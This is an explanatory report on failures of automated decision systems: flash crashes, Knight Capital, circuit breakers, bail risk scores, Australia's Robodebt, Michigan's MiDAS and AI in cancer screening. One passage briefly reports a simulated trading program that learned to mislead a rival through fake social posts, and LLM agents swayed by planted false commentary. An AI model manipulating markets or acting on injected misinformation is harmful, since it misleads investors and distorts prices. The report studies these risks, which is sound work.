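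Faulty information may have contributed. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2.44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived at least 5 to 20 seconds late. A firm that saw two conflicting prices for one share had good reason to stop trading. In 2015 US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. His orders made the market look weaker that afternoon, but he had switched off his program about five minutes before prices reached their lowest point.

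Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Their holdings tended to rise and fall with the price, second by second, whereas slower market makers tended to buy as the price fell. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency firms sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought. The evidence therefore does not support the idea that they changed strategy or that a malfunction drove their trading. Their ordinary behaviour offered little protection against a very large seller, and this had not been apparent during years of narrow spreads.

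### Knight Capital

The Knight Capital failure began inside one firm, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a program that took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that ran this program, but a technician missed one and no one checked the installation.

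That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the code that counted completed shares and stopped Power Peg when an order was filled, but they never retested the function. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending orders for trades that were already complete.

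The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight's staff were present throughout. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Managers saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. On average, the position grew by that much every second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The firm had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers tried to repair the router while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

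This is the handover problem that Bainbridge described, and a faster engineer would have helped only a little. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the losses almost immediately. Regulators had required such limits since 2011, and SEC (2013) reports that Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used test data in a live market, but it fixed only that fault.

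The harm to the public was much smaller than Knight's loss, because much of that money went to other traders. The prices of 37 stocks in which Knight made over half the trades moved by more than 10 per cent, and some investors bought or sold at bad prices as a result. But the rest of the market kept working. Investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a competitor in 2013.

People have made comparable mistakes. In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo who meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The error cost the firm about 40 billion yen (more than $300 million), partly because the exchange's computers failed to accept the cancellation. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after the trader Jérôme Kerviel took huge unauthorised positions. These cases show that leaving trading to people doesn't guarantee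 small losses, though they don't show how often people err compared with software.

### Panics among people

Markets run by people also have a poor record in a panic. In October 1929, before trading involved any computers, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost a quarter in two days. On 19 October 1987, when people still placed most orders by telephone or on a trading floor, it fell by 22.6 per cent, which remains its largest one-day percentage fall.

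A mechanical rule added to the selling in the crash of October 1987. Funds that used a strategy called portfolio insurance sold index futures as prices fell, to limit their losses. They sold about $4 billion worth on 19 October, and other traders who knew the rule could sell ahead of them. But the rule cannot fully explain the crash, because shares fell that month in all 23 countries that the economist Richard Roll examined, and many of them had little computerised trading. Many human dealers also withdrew from the market, and some stopped answering their telephones.

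The Dow took almost two years to regain its 1987 peak, whereas most prices recovered within half an hour in the 2010 flash crash. This comparison makes algorithms look better than they should, since investors in 1987 had also decided that shares were worth less. Still, automated trading has not so far produced a stock-market crash as damaging as the worst human ones. It has made sudden failures faster, which matters most to people who have an order in the market when one happens.

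### Deliberate delay

Exchanges now slow trading when prices move too far, and circuit breakers stop it altogether. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

Individual shares had no such protection across exchanges in May 2010. Regulators began pausing trading in some of them that June, and WatersTechnology's *13 Steps to Avoid the Next Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee wanted to extend the pauses to all but the least-traded shares and funds. From 2013, price bands replaced these pauses. Shares in most large companies must now trade within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes, though the bands are wider near the close. If the market stays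 at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010.

It is harder to show that pauses calm a market. The E-mini recovered straight after its five-second pause, but buyers might have returned at that price anyway. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) compared Nasdaq shares that were subject to the new pauses with others that were not. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and spreads rose afterwards.

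Pauses in trading can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Market makers value a fund by the shares it holds. With many of those shares halted, they could not value funds reliably, so some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before it halted trading. On its fourth day, the breaker ended trading within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then abandoned it.

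The American version did better in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered it four times in ten days. Trading resumed each time, and the market never fell as far as the 13 per cent threshold. A working group that included the exchanges found little sign of a rush to sell before the halts. The wider gap between the American thresholds probably helped, because prices must fall much further after one pause to trigger the next. Prices kept falling on some of those days, as they should when the news is bad. A pause gives people time to find buyers and check for errors, so it helps most when a fault or a shortage of buyers caused the fall.

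### Do AI traders follow the herd?

The algorithms of 2010 followed rules written by people. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read news and give reasons for a trade, so researchers have begun to test whether they copy other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated, with language models, an experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals. In the experiment, participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal about its value that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what others have done, and then buys, sells or waits. A rule adjusts the price after each trade.

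The AI agents followed their own signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They ignored their signals and traded for other reasons, such as what other traders did, in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for people. Hansen and Lee infer that AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles.

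The agents' reasoning makes this less reassuring. They avoided following the crowd largely because they failed to learn from earlier trades. In one case, earlier sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, and an agent then received a bad signal. Using only that signal, it valued the asset at 30 and bought. But the price already reflected what earlier sellers knew. Combining it with the bad signal gives a value of about 7, so the purchase would lose money on average.

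After Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying others was profitable, the agents copied in 47 per cent of decisions in one version of the game, where they had never copied before. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. A bank that wanted its agents to maximise profit would therefore have a good reason to train them to herd.

When the experimenters used red for good news and green for bad, the reverse of the usual convention, one of the four models made the wrong trade every time. If thousands of traders had relied on that model, they would all have made the same mistake. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may not have this weakness.

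Other experiments give conflicting results on whether AI agents calm a market. *LLM Trading* (2025) found that the agents kept prices near the asset's true value and produced only mild bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that the agents in such experiments may be too similar, since different strategies can destabilise a market by reacting to one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and fed bubbles. In another simulation, a trading program that controlled posts on a simulated social network learned to mislead a rival that traded on public mood, and raised its profit by about half.

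Better models do not necessarily make automated trading safer. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each model's response that corrected a wrong price and measured how similar the remaining parts were. More capable models resembled each other more, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging the trades of any number of such models, however varied, would remove only about half of the variation in a single model's trades, about the same reduction as averaging two independent traders.

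In their simulated market, this similarity helped as long as the information was good. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, claiming that the official estimate of value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level seen with traders who bought and sold at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, moved the price in the right direction in only 42 per cent of its trades.

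This experiment shows how agreement among the agents can become dangerous, but not that people would do better. Random traders don't read commentary, so they couldn't be misled, but a human crowd might have believed the same story. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow instructions. A similar problem occurred in real markets in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion in value before recovering within minutes. Traders could check that story quickly, but a plausible false claim about a bank's losses might take days to disprove.

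Panic can start without false information. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) placed AI agents in simulated bank runs and in a market where lenders decided whether to renew a loan. By trying to protect themselves, the agents could cause a collapse that all of them could have avoided. Arrangements that encouraged agents to commit early reduced the damage, but they had to take effect before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

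### Many firms using the same models

Financial regulators worry about shared models for similar reasons. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the major economies, warned in 2024 that widespread use of similar AI could make markets move together more closely. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms using the same models or data might take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress. It added that a weakness in a popular model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk.

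*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey by British regulators in which about three-quarters of financial firms used AI. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but few were fully autonomous. The survey covers everything from fraud checks to customer service, so it doesn't show how much trading is controlled by language models. No published study has established whether these models herd in live markets.

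Using several suppliers is an obvious precaution against one of them going offline, as cloud providers sometimes do. It would protect less against shared errors if, as Ross and colleagues found, capable models from different companies make similar judgements. A supplier might also change a model without the client noticing. Shelby points out that such a model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, and a monitoring system that checks only for outages would miss the decline.

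British law now allows the Treasury to designate outside suppliers as critical to the financial system, which brings them under direct supervision. Supervision could make a supplier more reliable, but it would not stop its customers from acting alike. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. A useful test would give many firms' trading systems the same misleading news at the same time and add up their orders, because testing each firm separately cannot show how much they would all try to sell together.

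## Bail and welfare decisions

If a court jails someone who would have returned for trial, or a welfare agency bills someone who owes nothing, the mistake may go unnoticed for years, whereas a faulty trading program shows up in prices within seconds. Bail and welfare errors mostly hurt one person at a time, so average harm is a fairer measure here than in markets, but it is also much harder to observe.

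After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge often sets bail, a sum the defendant loses if they don't return to court, and people who cannot pay stay in jail. In a hearing that may last only a few minutes, the judge has to predict what the defendant will do if released. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Many other states also let judges consider the risk of a new crime.

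### What better predictions could achieve

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on several years of New York City arrests. The model used the charge and the defendant's record and age to estimate the chance that the defendant would miss court. They then simulated a policy of jailing the people with the highest estimated risk. In the simulation, crime (mostly shorthand for missing court) fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, or the number jailed fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. Violent crime and the other categories they checked also fell. The policy could also reduce racial disparities.

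Comparing a model with judges is difficult because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Court records show whether a released defendant came back, but they can't show what a jailed defendant would have done. Suppose two men have identical files, and the judge jails one because he said in court that he was leaving town. The other goes home and returns for trial. A researcher who assumes that the first man would also have returned will count a model's recommendation to release him as correct, even though the model lacked the information that led the judge to jail him.

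Researchers cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by using differences between judges. Some New York judges are more lenient than others, and defendants are assigned to them largely by chance, so their caseloads are comparable. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 miss court. The researchers know how all of the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can have the model pick the ten riskiest to jail and count how many of the rest missed court. If six of those ten missed court, only nine of the remaining 80 did. The model would then have jailed as many people as the stricter judge, with nine missing court instead of 12.

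This method can only test the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judges did. Both headline figures also involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on the assumption that those people would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. The researchers checked how much hidden information could change their results and still found large gains, but the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect.

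The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. Human errors are therefore correlated too, because a judge who misreads one kind of defendant does so in case after case, though different judges may misread different kinds.

### What judges did with the scores

In the simulation the model replaces the judge, but American courts that adopted risk scores generally kept the judge and used the score to inform the decision. The law professor Megan Stevenson found virtually no evidence on how these tools affected jailing or crime in practice, so in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* she studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consult one.

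The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose at first by 13 percentage points. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared because judges were returning to their old habits. Stevenson also found that the total number released before trial had grown only a little, and that missed court dates and new crimes had increased. The simulation had predicted fewer people in jail with no increase in crime, but Kentucky's reduction in jailing was small and temporary, and it came with more new crimes.

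The tool did still influence judges. The economist Alex Albright (2024) compared Kentucky cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 50 per cent. Albright's explanation is that judges may face public blame when someone they release commits a violent crime, and the recommendation gives them something to point to. They face no such blame for jailing a person who would have returned to court, because nobody finds out. The missing outcomes that are a problem for researchers therefore also give judges a reason to be too strict.

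A judge can depart from a risk score without making a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied Kentucky as well as Virginia, whose judges use risk scores in sentencing, and concluded that the scores' effects depend crucially on how judges use them. Young offenders score as high risk because they reoffend more often, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, so a judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may fully agree with the forecast.

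The cleanest test is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The trial evaluated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system based on a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. The PSA scores the risks of missing court and committing a new crime from one to six, and flags a risk of violence. A second set of rules turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge can reject. For 30 months from 2017, the judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases.

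Showing the judge the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were weak signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed the same trial and found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions, and that following it without a judge would have made them worse.

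That conflicts with the New York simulation, but the two studies tested different things. The PSA is a short checklist, while the New York model could find patterns across hundreds of thousands of cases. The Dane County trial also covered one county with very few judges, who heard information from lawyers that the score left out. The trial's design may also have affected the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the trial to show that a judge's habits could distort the measured effect, for instance if seeing the score in half the cases changes how the judge handles the other half.

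A newer trial in Utah removes one of these complications. Judges there make the first decision about release by reading files on a computer, without a live hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) describes how the researchers obtained the same files. Because the judges couldn't observe the defendant's manner, the researchers can examine almost everything the judges knew.

None of these courts had a disaster that anyone could trace to a risk score. Judges can overrule the score, which limits both the harm it can do and the benefit. If judges came to follow it closely, many courts could make the same error, because many use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). For example, if courts began sending text reminders and more defendants turned up for trial, a score built on older data would overstate the risk in all of those courts at once. Jailed defendants would provide no evidence to correct it, because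 no one could observe whether they would have turned up if released.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had much less evidence for its method than the bail researchers had for theirs. Its Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule, without machine learning, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had understated their wages.

Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office usually knew only what a person had earned over a longer period, often a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of officials involved in the scheme, the department took the annual wage from tax records, divided it equally among the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, it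 asked the person to explain, and demanded repayment if they could not show that their original report was right.

A simplified example shows the error. A benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights, reports this truthfully and correctly receives $500 each time. The system averages her annual wage of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only $50. It therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850 that she does not owe.

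The calculation is correct only for people with steady earnings. People often claim benefits because their work is casual or seasonal, or because they are unemployed for part of the year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, noticed the flaw in 2017 and told ANU Reporter that he had thought, "they can't possibly have done that".

The woman in the example could have disproved the debt with payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that people had to find bank statements and payslips from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand them itself. Its letters did not explain how it had calculated the debt, and for some periods they included no phone number. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt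 royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported that year, as finding that the department did "nothing by way of investigation of discrepancies" before demanding explanations. Some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not prove otherwise.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), it raised at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people, partly by cutting their later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. The judge also refers to many documented deaths connected with the demands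 for repayment.

### Four years of warnings

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised officials that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal.

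Public criticism grew at the end of 2016, and in January 2017 the department paused the system to improve it. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the department restarted it. The Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's inquiry. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department kept using it. The department stopped in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that aspects of the method did not comply with the law.

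In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a first settlement. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to call it a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that made this view much harder to defend. In June 2026 the court set aside the 2021 orders and approved A$475 million in further compensation, on top of the original A$112 million. The new settlement covers a claim that officials deliberately or recklessly abused their powers.

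SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government of Robodebt, a scheme meant to save money, at more than A$2.4 billion. That sum apparently includes the cancelled debts, more than half of which the government had never collected, but the scheme still lost a great deal of money.

### Michigan's fraud findings

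Michigan made a similar mistake with more serious accusations. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided whether people claiming unemployment insurance had committed fraud. FOX 17 (2016) reported that innocent people faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined 62,784 MiDAS fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. This completed review is a better guide to how often MiDAS was wrong than the most often cited figure, 93 per cent, which comes from an early review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

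A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. In most of these cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to deceive anyone. The computer was better at detecting overpayments than intent, which it had little means of determining.

Averaging wages was also part of the problem in the cases that staff handled. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers about half of these cases. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person was secretly working while claiming benefits, and the investigators had not corrected this. Their cases may have differed from the ones the computer settled alone, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent isn't an exact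 measure of their contribution. But an error rate of 44 per cent after human review is still terrible, and it suggests that many investigators accepted the premise they were supposed to check.

### How much of the blame belongs to automation

On one view, the Robodebt software was only a tool for carrying out a bad policy. People chose the averaging rule and hid the legal advice, and a clerk with a calculator could have made every Robodebt error. Averaging also began before the online system, since Services Australia, the department's successor, lists a "manual intervention process" as the scheme's first stage.

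The rule would have been just as bad if staff had applied it by hand, but it would have harmed far fewer people. Information Age reports that the department aimed to raise as many cases in a week as it had usually raised in a year, and LSJ reports that by late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. If that suggests a usual figure of about 20,000 cases a year, staff working at the old pace would have reached at most 87,000 people in the scheme's lifetime, even if they had applied the same bad rule to every one. Automation would account for the other 346,000 or so people affected. This calculation is rough, but no plausible adjustment makes the difference small.

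Automation also removed an unrecognised check. Under the older practice, officers trying to establish a debt normally asked the employer or the recipient what the person had earned in each fortnight, and the answer often showed that there was no debt. Because this work was slow, the department also had a reason to concentrate on the cases that looked most serious. It lost that reason once a case took almost no work to open, and the checking was left to recipients. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

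Having staff in the process would not have been enough, though, because employees who can see a fault also need the authority to stop it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline workers when it designs a programme and give managers a process for responding to their concerns.

A mismatch between tax records and benefit records was a reasonable prompt for a person to look into a case. The harm came from treating the mismatch as proof. Around 200,000 people in the 2021 class action had debts that the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and other information, and the judge thought their claims were weak.

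Human caseworkers and judges also make errors. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had stopped automatic fraud findings, administrative judges still changed the agency's decision in 41 per cent of the cases they heard. People appeal when they think they have been wronged, and hearings bring out new facts, so the rate for all decisions was surely lower. Some appeals may also have concerned earlier findings by the computer, so the figure is only a rough sign of how often staff err. Outcomes also depend partly on which caseworker handles the case, just as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe decisions varying from judge to judge.

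Uneven errors of that kind are hard to correct because nobody can list the people whom a tired or severe official misjudged. A uniform error is easier to correct because the affected cases can be identified. The Australian government could identify the debts based on averaging, cancel them together and refund the money, and by the 2021 judgment it had returned A$707.9 million of the A$751 million. The department could have suspended averaging in 2017 as quickly as Waymo updated its cars, but it took until 2019 because the people in charge were defending averaging, which was supposed to bring in revenue.

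### Appeals as a fallback

When a state replaces its officials with software, the fallback is usually an appeal to a person, but appeals can miss most of the errors, as they did in Michigan. People there resolved 4,955 fraud findings through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total. The agency later reversed seven in ten of the rest. State auditors had found in 2016 that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people of fraud, and it is hard to contest an accusation without knowing the reason for it.

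In Australia, mass automation also overloaded the people who were supposed to help. Robodebt produced so many enquiries that the department hired temporary workers without the necessary expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia. The San Francisco blackout caused a similar queue, but Robodebt's lasted years instead of hours, and the people waiting had little money and few ways around the delay.

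Those who did reach the tribunal and won had only their own debts cancelled. Correcting cases one at a time is sensible when officials make scattered, unrelated mistakes, but here a single rule was behind hundreds of thousands of debts, so the first clear ruling against it should have stopped all of them. The department was not obliged to apply a ruling to other people's debts, and the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find them.

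The Royal Commission recommended publishing important rulings and making sure senior officials see them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decision systems, and a legal framework for automated decisions that includes a clear route to review and published rules that outsiders can examine. The government accepted the framework and the audit body in 2023, according to UTS (2023). From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law is due to require organisations to disclose when they use software to make decisions that significantly affect people. Parliament also passed a law in September 2026 to protect the new compensation from tax and benefit cuts. The law was expected to help about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

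Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such systems. He is probably right that disclosure would not have stopped a department determined to find savings. An independent auditor might have stopped it. Unlike rare disasters, these errors were common enough to find by taking a small random sample and asking employers for the payslips. At Michigan's error rate, a sample of 20 computer-made fraud findings would have contained about 17 that the agency could not defend.

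## Cancer detection in medicine

A cancer screening programme eventually learns about many of the tumours it missed, because the patients develop symptoms, whereas a court never finds out whether a defendant it jailed would have returned for trial. Doctors can also run randomised trials with tens of thousands of people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. Researchers in these two fields have also begun to measure how doctors perform once they are used to working with AI.

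In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. AI software can give each mammogram a risk score. If a programme uses the score to decide which mammograms need only one reader, the software replaces the second reader's judgement in those cases. The software can also mark suspicious areas, which replaces part of the first reader's search.

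In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The software replaces part of the doctor's visual search, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

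### One radiologist instead of two

MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, enrolled 105,934 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's method. A computer randomly assigned half the women to ordinary double reading without AI. For the other half, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7 per cent of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

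| | AI and usually one reader | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, is a better measure of what screening misses.

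*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Because the trial's standard allowed an increase of up to 20 per cent, this result showed that AI was not much worse, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

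At these rates, there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Apart from chance, the other 65 or so would have appeared later or never. None of the additional early-stage cancers confined to the milk ducts were of the lowest grade, which suggests that many of the finds were worthwhile. The next screening round should show more clearly whether the software helped doctors find cancers early, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers if it did. The researchers plan to study that round, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

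MASAI shows that one radiologist with this software can do at least as well as two without it, though the trial took place in Sweden and most of its readers were experienced. It doesn't show that the software could work alone. Radiologists recalled only about 2 per cent of the women in the AI group, so a screening programme that automatically recalled everyone with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls.

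An average improvement can also hide a weakness that every user of the software shares. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those in the other group found 40. The difference may well be due to chance, but two hospitals that use the same software could miss the same kind of tumour.

When software failures left 342 mammograms without an AI analysis, radiologists double-read them as usual. This fallback was easy because radiologists were still double-reading half of all the mammograms for the trial. After full adoption, a programme might employ only enough radiologists for the reduced workload. In an outage, they could double-read about 56 per cent of the usual number of mammograms. However, most of the other women could safely wait a few days for the software to be restored, whereas a stalled taxi blocks the road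 immediately.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The evidence of benefit is less consistent in colonoscopy. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that detection improved among doctors of all skill levels in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. But ReachMD describes a German trial of 914 patients in which experienced doctors did not do significantly better with AI. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports that specialist centres also saw no significant gain in a trial of patients with an inherited risk of bowel cancer.

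Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who had become used to AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software.

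After the doctors began using AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention when it was off.

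The study was observational, so other changes could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers had no data on inspection times. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which can happen when an unusually good period ends.

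Another reason for caution is that on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, about three points below the rate before the software arrived. If AI did not make the doctors worse while it was running, something else lowered detection by at least three points, which would be half or more of the fall on days without AI. The three-point difference could be due to chance. But if patients and workload did not change much, the study suggests something worse than deskilling, because these doctors would have found adenomas more often if the centres had never introduced the software.

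Budzyń and colleagues point out that the same effect could have distorted the randomised trials. If using AI makes doctors in a trial less attentive on days without it, the trial will overstate how much the software improves on ordinary practice.

The decline may have mattered less to patients than the headline figure suggests. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. The additional adenomas they missed were therefore probably less dangerous, although the study was too small to be sure.

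### Newer evidence on deskilling

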